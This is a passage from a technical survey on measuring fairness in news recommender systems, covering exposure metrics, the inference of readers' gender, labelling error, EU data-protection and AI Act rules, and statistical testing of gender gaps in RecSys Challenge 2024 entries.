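- If the gap is small in new readers' first clicks and grows as the site personalises their pages, the recommender is a likely cause.
- If women report more interest in sport than their clicks suggest, the clicks understate it.
- If women who receive more sport for a month keep reading it once the extra stories stop, lack of exposure was probably holding them back.

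A gap that remained after all these tests could still come from upbringing or from the way newspapers cover sport. Whether a news site should counteract that is a question of values, and the answer may reasonably vary by topic. It does little harm if women see fewer match reports. A similar gap in stories about job openings, health warnings or an election is more serious, because people act on that information.

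A publisher can also choose a target between the two extremes. One method surveyed by Corrêa da Silva and Jannach combines each person's own target with a system-wide target set by experts. If editors set the common target at 45% sport and gave it half the weight, the target would be 52.5% for the men in the example and 37.5% for the women. The average gap would shrink from three stories in ten to one and a half.

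### Fair exposure for publishers and authors

Publishers do compete with each other, because a page has only so many places. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, developed a way to build rankings that are as useful as possible to readers while meeting a chosen condition on exposure. In a common version of that condition, each article's exposure $E$ is proportional to its merit $M$:

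$$\frac{E_i}{M_i}=\frac{E_j}{M_j}$$

Suppose two publishers have reports on the same storm, with merit scores of 0.80 and 0.79. Under the weights that nDCG uses, first place gets an exposure of 1 and second place gets 0.63. A system that always ranks by score therefore gives the first publisher 59% more exposure for about 1% more merit. No single ranking can correct this, so *Equity of Attention* (2018) requires attention to be proportional to relevance when both are added up over many rankings. In this example, the first report should rank first in about 51% of impressions and the second in the rest.

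Some definitions of fairness leave out merit. *ProFairRec* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) divides news publishers into groups, such as popular and unpopular, and requires the system to recommend each group's articles at the same rate. If 1,000 articles from popular publishers get 50,000 recommendations and 100 articles from unpopular publishers get 1,000, the rates are 50 and 10 per article. The unpopular group would need 5,000 recommendations to match the higher rate. Wu, Qi and colleagues found that exposure in MIND was skewed across publishers, but outsiders cannot check this from the public files alone because the files do not name publishers.

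*TFROM* (2021) describes a "uniform" rule, which gives a publisher exposure in proportion to its number of items, and a "quality weighted" rule, which uses the items' total quality instead. Under the uniform rule, a publisher can gain exposure by producing more articles, however poor. The quality-weighted rule avoids that but needs a measure of quality. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) observes that researchers often use relevance as a stand-in for an item's worthiness, but that worthiness itself remains undefined.

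If a news recommender estimates merit from clicks, a small publisher whose stories always appeared at the bottom of the page will receive a low score, and its low exposure will then look proportionate to its merit. An editor's rating would avoid this circularity but would introduce the editor's own preferences.

Exposure is also an imperfect measure of what publishers gain. For example, a local politics reporter gains little from a thousand views by people with no interest in local politics. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) notes that equal exposure may not bring equal income when income per view varies between items or contexts. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) shows that proportional exposure can leave some items worse off than they would be under a reasonable baseline, and that some items would do better with another item's positions in the rankings.

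Measures of fairness between individual items have technical faults too. Rampisela (2025) identifies several in her doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*. Some have a best or worst score that no real set of recommendation lists can reach. For example, a site that recommends ten articles to each of 100 readers has only 1,000 places to fill, so it cannot give 3,000 articles equal exposure. Other measures are undefined for some inputs or ignore how often the system recommended an item.

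### Fairness between individual readers

Individual fairness means treating similar readers similarly. It compares people without using gender or any other sensitive attribute, so in principle a researcher can test it on MIND. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, write the condition for two people $u$ and $u'$ as

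$$D\big(S(u),S(u')\big)\le d(u,u')$$

where $S$ is the accuracy of a person's list, $D$ is the difference between two accuracies and $d$ is the distance between the two people's profiles. The more alike two readers are, the less their accuracy may differ.

They found that no existing measure captured both halves of this definition. Neither the standard deviation of accuracy nor the Gini index accounts for how similar people are. The Gini index is an inequality score that is 0 when everyone's accuracy is equal and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. Measures based on "envy" calculate how much better off a person would be with someone else's list, but one of these never rose above 0.0052 for any model or dataset, so it could hardly distinguish between models. A measure called UF does use similarity, but it compares the items that two people receive and doesn't account for whether either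 person wanted them.

In one test, Rampisela and colleagues gave everyone a list of relevant items, then replaced the lists with useless ones for another 10% of people at a time. They expected unfairness to peak when half the people had useless lists. The standard deviation did peak there, but UF barely changed, and the Gini index kept rising as more people lost their good lists. UF's result is a clear fault for this purpose. The Gini result is more debatable, since a service that works for one person in ten is arguably more unequal than one that works for five in ten.

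Their replacement, Pairwise User unFairness (PUF), takes the difference in accuracy for each pair of readers, multiplies it by the pair's similarity and averages the results. For $m$ readers:

$$\mathrm{PUF}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{u<u'}\mathrm{sim}(u,u')\,\big|S(u)-S(u')\big|$$

The sum here counts each pair once. The formula printed in the paper counts each pair twice, so it can reach 2 even though the stated maximum is 1.

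Take three readers. Ana and Ben have a similarity of 0.8, and Carl has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. If the nDCG scores are 0.9 for Ana, 0.4 for Ben and 0.4 for Carl, then

$$\mathrm{PUF}=\frac{0.8\times0.5+0.1\times0.5+0.1\times0}{3}=0.15$$

If Ben's score rises to 0.9, the two similar readers get equal service and PUF falls to 0.03. The standard deviation is 0.24 in both cases.

PUF can also make an inaccurate model look fair. On a dataset of short videos, the least accurate of seven models had the fairest score, 0.0001, on the version of PUF based on nDCG. It had recommended something relevant to only about 4% of people, so there was little accuracy to distribute unequally. A low PUF therefore means little without the model's accuracy figures.

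Rampisela and colleagues tested PUF on music, video and film data, calculating similarity from the items that two people had both chosen. This method would be less reliable for news because stories are short-lived. Two football fans who visit on different days may share no articles and so count as completely dissimilar. Comparing topics instead would reduce this problem. But if a site has shown different stories to a man and a woman with the same interests, their histories will still differ, and PUF will give little weight to any difference in how well the site serves them.

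Group fairness does not guarantee individual fairness either. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to recommend films, jobs and music, and measured inequality of nDCG between groups and between individuals. In the best case for films, the Gini index was 0.13 across twelve groups defined by gender, age and occupation, and 0.71 across individuals. Some of that difference arises because group averages hide differences within each group. If half the men and half the women get perfect lists and everyone else gets useless ones, both groups have an average nDCG of 0.5, so the Gini index is 0 across groups but 0.5 across individuals.

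No measure of individual fairness in the study ranked the models in the same order as a measure of group fairness on every dataset. However, the Gini index and the Atkinson index, another inequality score, each identified the same model as fairest at both the individual and group levels on each of the three datasets. An auditor who lacks data on sensitive attributes might use either index to choose between models, but three datasets are weak evidence, and none of them concerned news.

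PUF can miss a group disparity. Suppose two men have identical histories and each have an nDCG of 0.8, two women have identical histories and each have an nDCG of 0.4, and the men's histories have nothing in common with the women's. Both readers in each similar pair have the same nDCG, so PUF is exactly 0, even though the women's nDCG is half the men's. An auditor has to know which readers are women to find that gap.

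## Obtaining readers' sensitive attributes

Auditors can get readers' sensitive attributes from account details, from surveys linked to the click log, by inference from clicks, or from statistics about the area where a reader lives.

| Source | Attributes | Readers covered | Main error | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | Gender, age, postcode | Account holders who fill in the field | False or outdated entries, shared accounts | Casual visitors, people who skip the question |
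| Linked surveys | Any, including politics | Usually hundreds or a few thousand | Small samples, untrue answers | People who refuse to take part |
| Inference from clicks | Mainly gender and age | Everyone with a click history | Wrong labels for people with unusual tastes | New readers |
| Area statistics | Ethnicity, income | Everyone with a known location | Wrong labels for people unlike their neighbours | People with a hidden or false location |

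### Account details and surveys

Account details are easy for an auditor to obtain, but few readers supply them. EB-NeRD includes gender for 7% of readers. Kruse and colleagues sampled 50,000 account holders, of whom 67% had disclosed their gender. If that sample is typical, only about one reader in ten has an account, so most of the missing data comes from people who never registered. In the Microsoft News data used in *FairRec*, Wu and colleagues had the gender of 42% of readers, and 59% of those were men.

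Researchers often exclude readers whose sensitive attributes aren't recorded. *Analysis of Bias in Gathering Information Between User Attributes in News Application* (2019) compared men's and women's clicks on political and social news in the Japanese app Gunosy, using only readers with a recorded gender and age.

Surveys can cover attributes that publishers don't collect in their account forms, such as political opinion. Tracking panels, which record people's browsing across many sites, can show behaviour that is missing from one publisher's log. *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability* (2020) used browsing records from people of known gender and age, and found that women visited an average of 140 different web domains and men 161. However, people who agree to such tracking probably worry less about privacy than others.

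The main drawback is sample size. With the 593 participants in IDEA, about two-thirds of them women, the margin of error on a yes-or-no difference between women and men can reach about 8.5 percentage points, so a real gap of 10 points would barely exceed it. A publisher that collected 4,000 answers, split evenly between women and men, would reduce the margin to about 3 points and could also use the answers to check the accuracy of labels from other sources.

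### Inferring gender from clicks

Most inference methods come from work on advertising and personalisation. *Demographic Prediction based on User's Browsing Behavior* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2007) predicted a user's gender and age from those of other people who visited the same web pages.

*User Modeling Combining Access Logs, Page Content and Semantics* (2011) tried to predict the gender, age and income of readers of a major news site. Article metadata predicted gender with a score of about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. This score is the break-even point, where precision (the share of readers classified as men who are men) equals recall (the share of all men who are classified as men). Predictions for readers aged 41 to 50 were barely better than chance, and income was very hard to predict.

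By 2019, researchers working with Microsoft News data had turned to neural networks to predict readers' gender. Their model summarised the titles, bodies and categories of a reader's articles separately, gave more weight to the informative words and stories, and made its prediction from the combined summary. *FairRec* later applied the same idea to recommended articles in its gender test.

It is hard to check such labels without asking people. In *Gender and Interest Targeting for Sponsored Post Advertising at Tumblr* (2016), editors looked at the profiles of 1,007 users of the blogging site. They marked 573 gender predictions correct and 9 incorrect, and could not decide on the other 425. Accuracy is 98% if we ignore the undecided cases and 57% if all of those predictions were wrong. People whose profiles make their gender obvious may also be easier for the classifier to label, so the true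 accuracy could be well below 98%.

### Using area statistics

US lenders are often not allowed to ask applicants their race, so regulators have estimated it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on the racial mix of each surname and each place. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, report that the method supported a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and that other researchers found it tended to exaggerate racial gaps.

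A click log has no surnames, so location is the only proxy left for readers' sensitive attributes. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviors* (2017) describes earlier research that joined search queries from different US postcodes to census data. A news publisher could do the same with its click log if the areas it records are small and differ in ethnicity or income. EB-NeRD's five types of area are too broad. Location can't be used to infer gender because men make up about half the population almost everywhere.

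### How random labelling errors shrink a gap

Suppose an auditor wants to compare how often men and women get a sport story in first place. Let $p_M$ and $p_W$ be the true rates. Let $a$ be the share of readers labelled men who are men, and $b$ the share of readers labelled women who are women.

If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, women wrongly labelled as men get sport at the same rate as other women, and the same holds for mislabelled men. The rates that the auditor observes are then mixtures:

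$$\text{labelled men: } a\,p_M+(1-a)\,p_W \qquad \text{labelled women: } b\,p_W+(1-b)\,p_M$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{observed gap}=(a+b-1)\,(p_M-p_W)$$

If 70% of the labels in each group are correct, the measured gap is 0.4 times the true gap, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 4. If only 50% are correct, the measured gap is zero. An audit that uses poor labels can therefore make an unfair system look fair.

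An unbalanced audience also shrinks the measured gap. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 70% of men and 70% of women, and 85% of readers are men, which is the share among EB-NeRD readers who disclosed their gender. Then 93% of the readers it labels as men are men, but only 29% of those it labels as women are women, because mislabelled men outnumber correctly labelled women. The multiplier falls to 0.22, so a 10-point gap appears as 2.2 points.

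An auditor who knows $a$ and $b$ can divide the observed gap by the multiplier to recover the true gap. The division also enlarges the margin of error, by a factor of 2.5 when the multiplier is 0.4 and 4.5 when it is 0.22.

### Why labels inferred from clicks can exaggerate a gap

The correction fails when the same clicks determine both the label and the recommendations. Suppose 70 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women read mainly sport. A classifier labels every sport reader a man and everyone else a woman, so each label is correct for 70% of the people who receive it. The recommender puts a sport story first for every sport reader and nobody else.

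The true gap is 40 points, but the gap measured with the inferred labels is 100 points, because every reader labelled a man gets sport and no reader labelled a woman does. If the labelling errors were random, the formula would give a measured gap of 16 points. Using that formula to correct the observed 100 points would give 250, which is impossible.

Chen and colleagues use the same numbers for a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. In another example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, but most of that group lives in the poor one. A true gap of 10 points then appears as 46. In real mortgage data, the gap was generally overestimated, and the size of the error depended heavily on the confidence threshold for assigning a label.

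They propose using probabilities in place of labels. If reader $i$ has probability $w_i$ of being a man and outcome $Y_i$ (1 for sport in first place, 0 otherwise), the estimated rate for men is

$$\hat{p}_M=\frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and the rate for women uses $1-w_i$. In the sport example, each sport reader counts as 0.7 of a man and everyone else as 0.3. The estimates are 70% and 30%, which is correct.

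This works if gender makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same proxy. That condition fails in the lending example with the 10-point gap, where the weighted estimate is 18.

The condition suits an audit of recommendations better than an audit of accuracy. NRMS receives only a click history, so a man and a woman with identical histories get the same ranking of the same candidate articles. Accuracy also depends on what they click next, which may differ between them. Both audits require gender probabilities that are correct for the whole audience, and a classifier trained on the few readers who disclosed their gender may estimate them incorrectly.

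*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses another approach, quantification, which estimates how many people in a sample belong to a group without needing a reliable label for each person. In a simple version, the auditor measures a gender classifier's errors on readers whose gender is known, separately for each outcome.

| | Sport story first | Other story first |
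|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Men whom the classifier labels men | 90% | 50% |
| Women whom the classifier labels men | 50% | 10% |
| Readers labelled men | 740 | 260 |
| Estimated number of men | 600 | 400 |

If $x$ is the share of men among readers who got sport first, then $0.9x+0.5(1-x)=0.74$, so $x=0.6$. The same calculation gives 0.4 for the other readers. Sport therefore comes first for 60% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 20 points, compared with 48 points using the raw labels. The estimate assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on readers who have not stated their gender.

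### When readers choose whether to disclose

Readers who state their gender may differ from those who don't. For example, women who read a lot of sport might fill in their profiles more often than other women. The gap between men and women would then be smaller among readers who state their gender than among all readers.

An auditor can calculate how much this could matter by assigning the missing readers to whichever gender makes the gap largest, and then smallest. Let $n_M$ and $n_W$ be the numbers of disclosing men and women, and $s_M$ and $s_W$ the numbers of them who got sport first. Among readers of unknown gender, $k_1$ got sport first and $k_0$ did not. The limits are

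$$\text{largest gap}=\frac{s_M+k_1}{n_M+k_1}-\frac{s_W}{n_W+k_0}$$

$$\text{smallest gap}=\frac{s_M}{n_M+k_0}-\frac{s_W+k_1}{n_W+k_1}$$

In the EB-NeRD sample of account holders, 28,404 people identified as men and 5,030 as women, and the gender of the other 16,566 is unknown. If sport came first for 40% of the men, 30% of the women and 35% of the rest, the men's rate would be 10 points higher than the women's among readers who disclosed their gender. Across the whole sample, the difference could be anywhere from −38 to +41 points, depending on the gender of the rest, so without further assumptions the data don't show which gender gets sport first more often.

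The extremes are implausible because they require that, among readers who didn't disclose their gender, everyone who got sport is of one gender and everyone who didn't is of the other. A moderate assumption, that non-disclosing men and women each differ from disclosing ones by at most 5 points, narrows the range for the gap to between about 6 and 14 points. A publisher could test that assumption by surveying a random sample of the people who left the field blank.

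Area statistics can set similar limits on the gap. In the lending example with a true gap of 10 points, each neighbourhood has 100 applicants. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from the advantaged group and 73 approvals, so at least 43 of those approvals must have gone to that group. The poor neighbourhood has 30 applicants from the advantaged group and 27 approvals, and anywhere from none to all of those approvals could have gone to that group. The gap could therefore be anywhere from −14 to +94 points.

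### EU law in December 2026

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories, listed in a note in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list, so a publisher needs an ordinary legal basis to use them but not an Article 9 exception.

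In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data that reveal a sensitive attribute indirectly. A publisher that estimates readers' politics from their clicks therefore needs an exception, just as it would if it asked them.

The EU's AI Act provides an exception that allows the use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The original version, in Article 10(5), applied only to providers of high-risk AI systems. Van Bekkum (2024) examined that version in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* as part of a wider conflict between non-discrimination and data protection.

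The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with Article 4a. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 4a extends the exception to providers of other AI systems and to the organisations that use those systems (deployers), but does not require them to look for bias.

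The extension probably covers news recommenders. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes software that infers recommendations from its inputs, and the Act's high-risk list does not name news recommendation. The closest entry on that list covers systems intended to influence elections or voting.

A publisher must also show that the processing is strictly necessary and that the possible bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a puts special emphasis on systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, which describes a recommender retrained on clicks on its own recommendations. But the regulation's example of such harm concerns permits and licences. A publisher could make a reasonable case for checking whether ethnic minorities see less election news, but a much weaker one for checking differences in how much sports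 news they see.

The conditions of Article 4a affect how a publisher can run an audit:

- The publisher must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and record its reasons.
- It must pseudonymise the data, limit their reuse and control who has access.
- It may not pass them to other parties.
- It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

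Because Article 4a bans sharing the data, a newspaper cannot rely on it to publish a click log with readers' political opinions or to give one to an independent auditor. Deleting the data also makes it harder to repeat the audit after the next retraining. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for a narrow scope and strong safeguards.

University researchers will usually need another exception, such as explicit consent. The amended AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but data protection law still applies to the personal data in them.

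A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. The European Commission wanted to establish that data are not necessarily personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, so the current GDPR rules still apply.

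### Re-identifying readers

Readers can still be identified from pseudonymised click logs. Ekstra Bladet replaced each reader's ID with a salted hash, a code computed from the ID and a random value. Someone who knows a reader's ID cannot recompute the code, but may be able to recognise the reader's clicks.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of EB-NeRD's 1.1 million readers, or about 1,100 people, opened each of three little-read articles. If readers chose each article independently, only about one reader would have opened any particular two. A colleague who had seen someone reading all three could probably find that person's record, because the chance that anyone else had opened all three would be about 1 in 900. Real choices are not independent, because people who read one obscure story about a town council often read the next, so identification might take a few more articles.

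Identifying someone from their record would reveal everything else they had opened, as well as their gender, age band and type of area if they had disclosed them. Adding political opinion or ethnicity to the records would make each identification more harmful. A publisher can reduce the risk by calculating the gaps itself and releasing only totals for large groups, but outsiders then have to trust its calculations.

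## Measuring differences between groups of readers

Kruse and colleagues compared the recommendations made to women and men in their evaluation of RecSys Challenge 2024, the competition built on EB-NeRD. They gave each of 200,000 readers one artificial impression containing the same 250 newly published articles, which no reader had seen, and every entry ranked those articles for every reader. For the 28,404 men and 5,030 women who had stated their gender, Kruse and colleagues then published the share of each group's recommendations that came from each news category.

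This design removes two possible causes of a gap. All readers had the same candidate articles, so an earlier recall step could not have offered women less sport. Nobody had read any of the articles, so men's lists could not have lost sport stories that the men had already opened. Any remaining gap comes from the data the model had about each reader, which was mainly the click history. Entrants could also use profile details, so some models may have used the gender field itself.

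### Gender gaps in the challenge entries

Across the 32 entries with the highest AUC, sport's share of recommendations was on average 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men. The shares of entertainment and of articles with negative sentiment were each 2.6 points higher for women. The average sport gap was 4.7 points for the top 48 entries and 3.1 for all 78, which implies a gap of about 1.5 points for entries 33 to 48 and about half a point for the rest. The gap is probably smaller in lower-ranked entries because a model that has learned little about its readers ranks articles in much the same way for everyone.

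Accuracy does not determine the gap, however. The table shows eight models from the leading teams. A minus sign means women got less of the category than men.

| Model | AUC | Sport, all readers | Sport gap | Entertainment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (winning team) | 0.89 | 31.0% | −14.5 | +11.3 |
| DIN | 0.72 | 38.0% | −14.3 | +7.0 |
| LightGBM (winning team) | 0.88 | 26.1% | −13.4 | +4.1 |
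| NRMS | 0.61 | 26.5% | −10.2 | +1.7 |
| CatBoost (winning team) | 0.88 | 13.1% | −6.5 | +2.0 |
| CatBoostQL (runner-up) | 0.88 | 2.0% | −1.3 | +6.4 |
| CatBoostPL (runner-up) | 0.88 | 1.4% | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| HUIM (runner-up) | 0.87 | 31.9% | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Random ranking | 0.50 | 16.8% | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The Transformer and HUIM have similar AUCs and recommend about the same amount of sport, but only the Transformer has a large gender gap. So a model can predict clicks well on this dataset without giving women much less sport. HUIM is not an obvious choice for a newspaper, though, because a third of its recommendations were auto-generated content and only 0.6% were in the news category.

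The random ranking reflects the mix of articles available. Sport made up 16.8% of its recommendations, or about 42 of the 250 articles. In the top 32 entries, sport made up 25.2% of recommendations, 1.5 times the share in the random ranking.

Kruse and colleagues give the Transformer's sport gap as 11.3 points in their text and 14.5 in their table. The table is probably right. Its seven categories cover all the recommendations, so the gaps must add up to zero, and they do with −14.5 but not with −11.3. Kruse and colleagues may have taken the 11.3 from the neighbouring column, where the entertainment gap is +11.3. The same check suggests that the gap in positive articles for all 78 entries should be −1.3 points, not the printed +1.3.

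An auditor should report the ratio between groups as well as the gap in percentage points. CatBoostQL's sport share is only 1.3 points lower for women than for men, but sport makes up just 2% of its recommendations, so the gap is about two-thirds of its overall sport share. The Transformer's gap is 14.5 points, which is a little under half of its overall sport share.

Most of the models fail a test of recommendation parity by category, but these figures can't establish whether the models exaggerated readers' habits, because Kruse and colleagues don't report how much sport the two groups had clicked on before. The public files include click histories and the gender field, so an auditor could count those earlier clicks.

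### How much of a gap could be chance

A different sample of 5,030 women would have produced a slightly different gap. If $p_W$ and $p_M$ are the shares of women and men who get a sport story in first place, and $n_W$ and $n_M$ are the numbers of readers, the usual 95% margin of error on the gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_W(1-p_W)}{n_W}+\frac{p_M(1-p_M)}{n_M}}$$

With a 25% share in both groups, this gives

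$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1875}{5030}+\frac{0.1875}{28404}}\approx 0.013$$

or about ±1.3 percentage points. The same figure is a safe upper limit for longer lists. For a given average, readers' shares of sport vary most when every list is either all sport or no sport, and a single recommended article is exactly that case. If the places in a ten-article list varied independently, the margin would be only about ±0.4 points.

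The average gap of 6.3 points is far larger than chance would produce. HUIM's gap of 1.2 points could be due to chance, because it falls within the margin of about ±1.4 points at a sport share of 32%. CatBoostQL's gap is almost the same size but probably isn't due to chance, because its margin is only ±0.4 points, since shares near zero vary less.

Most of the margin of error comes from the smaller group, women. Increasing the number of men from 28,404 to a million would reduce it only from 1.3 to 1.2 points, whereas doubling the number of women would reduce it to 1.0. A larger sample would not correct for false gender labels or for differences between readers who state their gender and those who do not.

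Real logs raise another problem, because each reader appears many times. EB-NeRD has about 34 impressions per reader. If an auditor counted every impression as a separate person, the margin would appear to shrink from 1.3 points to 0.2. That is far too small, because a woman who gets no sport on Monday will probably get none on Tuesday either. The bootstrap can avoid the error if the auditor resamples readers instead of impressions:

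1. Draw readers at random from the log, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. Keep all the impressions of each reader drawn, and calculate the gap.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

### Small subgroups

An auditor may also want to compare women under 30, or women in rural districts, with other readers. If the subgroup has 300 women and the comparison group is all 28,404 men, the margin of error on the difference is about ±5 points at a sport share of 25%. The auditor could easily miss a true gap of 4 points.

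The formula itself becomes unreliable in very small groups, so Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use two tests in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. They count the people with and without the outcome, inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a margin like the one above. Otherwise they use a Bayesian estimate, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, updates those probabilities with the observed counts, and draws many plausible pairs of rates, one for people inside the group and one for people outside it. The interval is the middle 95% of the gaps between the paired rates.

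Suppose 2 of 20 women in a subgroup get a sport story first, compared with 25% of a very large number of other readers. The observed gap is −15 percentage points. The ordinary formula gives a range from −28 to −2, which suggests a real disparity, but the lower end would mean that −3% of the women get a sport story first, which is impossible. The Bayesian range, −22 to +5, includes zero, so 20 women are not enough to establish a gap.

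Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. If 10% of all readers get a particular election story, the chance that 35 randomly chosen readers all miss it is $0.9^{35}$, or 2.5%. In a smaller group, even if nobody got the story, that could plausibly be chance. Ferrara and colleagues also calculate a minimum group size of 35.

One older method multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, which reduces false alarms from tiny groups. But it makes a 20-point gap for 1% of readers count as only 0.2 points, so a system could pass the audit while serving a minority badly. If the auditor reports the unweighted gap with its margin of error instead, a wide margin shows that the size of the gap is uncertain.

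### Training the same model again

Two copies of a model trained on the same data can differ because training includes random choices, such as the order of the examples. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues trained the same classifier 50 times. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the gap in error rates between groups varied widely. Most of this variation came from the order of the examples, and it fell sharply when they fixed the order and changed only the model's starting values.

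Researchers have traced differences in a model's fairness score between training runs to under-represented groups. The model's predictions for these groups are less certain, so the last few batches of training data can change them. The researchers were also able to improve the fairness score by choosing the order of the data for a single pass. A developer who trains a model ten times and reports only the fairest run could therefore present chance variation as an improvement.

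Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found similar variation in speech recognition. They adapted the same model six times, changing only the seed, a number that fixes the random choices. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the error rate varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. The usual interval, computed by resampling one run's test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. The error rate on new recordings of the kind used in training varied by only 0.04 points, so choosing the most accurate run would not have identified the fairest.

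Neither study tested a news recommender, and the effect may be smaller on a large click log. When Ginjala and colleagues used about twice as much training data, from more varied recordings, the seed mattered less on most measures. Kruse and colleagues ran each method in the challenge once and recommend repeating the runs with only the seed changed. Until someone does, we don't know how much of the difference between two models in the table is due to chance in training.

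The repeats are easy to use once an auditor has them. Suppose five runs of one model give sport gaps of 8.4, 11.9, 10.2, 9.1 and 11.4 points. Their mean is 10.2 and their standard deviation, $\sigma$, is about 1.5. If a rival model varies by the same amount, two single runs must differ by more than

$$1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\times1.5 \approx 4.2$$

points before the difference exceeds ordinary variation between runs. A single run of the rival with a gap of 7 points would not clearly be fairer than a typical run of the first model. Five runs of each would reduce the threshold to about 2 points. A standard deviation from five runs is itself only a rough estimate, so these thresholds are approximate.

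Ganesh and colleagues propose measuring how much the gap changes between passes through the data in one training run, which takes less computation. This worked in their experiments, but they trained for 300 passes and measured from the hundredth onwards. A recommender that trains for only a few passes gives an auditor far fewer measurements.

### Many comparisons

The eight models and seven news categories in the challenge results give 56 gender gaps. If an auditor tests each one at the 5% level, some will probably look significant even if no real differences exist. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in $k$ independent comparisons:

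$$1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $k=56$, this is 94%. The true figure for the challenge would differ somewhat because the comparisons are not independent. All the models ranked articles for the same readers, and a lower share of sport means a higher share of something else.

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so each gap would have to be significant at about the 0.09% level. This prevents most false alarms but also misses real differences. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025) cites simulations in which tests detected fewer than 60% of real differences when the chance of any false alarm was controlled across just ten comparisons.

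The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It accepts some false alarms but aims to keep them to about 5% of the reported gaps, on average. The auditor sorts the $k$ p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if no real gap exists. The auditor then finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_j \le 0.05\,\frac{j}{k}$$

and reports that gap and all those before it. Suppose the p-values for one model's seven categories are 0.001, 0.008, 0.019, 0.028, 0.045, 0.45 and 0.80. Without a correction, five gaps are significant. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four, since the fourth limit is 0.029 and the fifth is 0.036. Bonferroni keeps only the first.

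Making fewer comparisons also helps. Ginjala and colleagues chose their main group and measure before looking at any results. An auditor of a news site could likewise choose the gap in election news as the main test before seeing the results, and treat the other categories as leads for later work.

### Trivial gaps in large logs

In a very large sample, unlike in a small subgroup, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Suppose a publisher knew the gender of 1.1 million readers, half of them women. If sport made up about 25% of recommendations, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be ±0.16 percentage points. A gap of 0.2 points would be statistically significant, although it amounts to two sport stories in every 1,000 recommendations.

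*Inference at Scale* (Ihemelandu and Ekstrand, 2023) simulated pairs of recommenders and search systems with up to 20,000 users or queries. At the largest sample sizes, significance tests detected even very small differences almost every time, so the paper recommends reporting the size of a difference along with its p-value.

The sign test and the Wilcoxon test, both common, also gave too many false alarms in large samples. Neither directly compares averages. If a new model slightly improves the ranking for most readers but makes it much worse for a few, the average can stay the same. The sign test counts how many readers gained and how many lost, so its result may still favour the new model. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand advise against both tests for data of this size. The t-test and the randomisation test gave about the expected number of false alarms at all sample sizes.

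An auditor can decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then compare that threshold with the full range of values within the margin of error. If an editor sets the threshold at 2 points, the challenge entries' average gap of 6.3 ± 1.3 is large enough to matter. A gap of 0.2 ± 0.16 is real but too small to matter. A gap of 3 ± 5 among 300 women could be negligible or serious, and the auditor should say so instead of reporting that the test found no significant difference.

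### Predicting gender from the recommendations

Two groups of readers can be recommended the same mix of categories but different articles. The gender test in *FairRec* can detect this difference because its classifier uses the individual articles in a reader's top $K$ recommendations.

The test measures recommendation parity because, if every possible list is equally likely for a woman and a man, the list contains no information about gender and no classifier can beat guessing. For a single recommended article and equal numbers of women and men, the best achievable accuracy is

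$$\frac12+\frac14\sum_v\big|P(v\mid\text{woman})-P(v\mid\text{man})\big|$$

The sum covers every article $v$, so each difference in exposure makes gender easier to predict.

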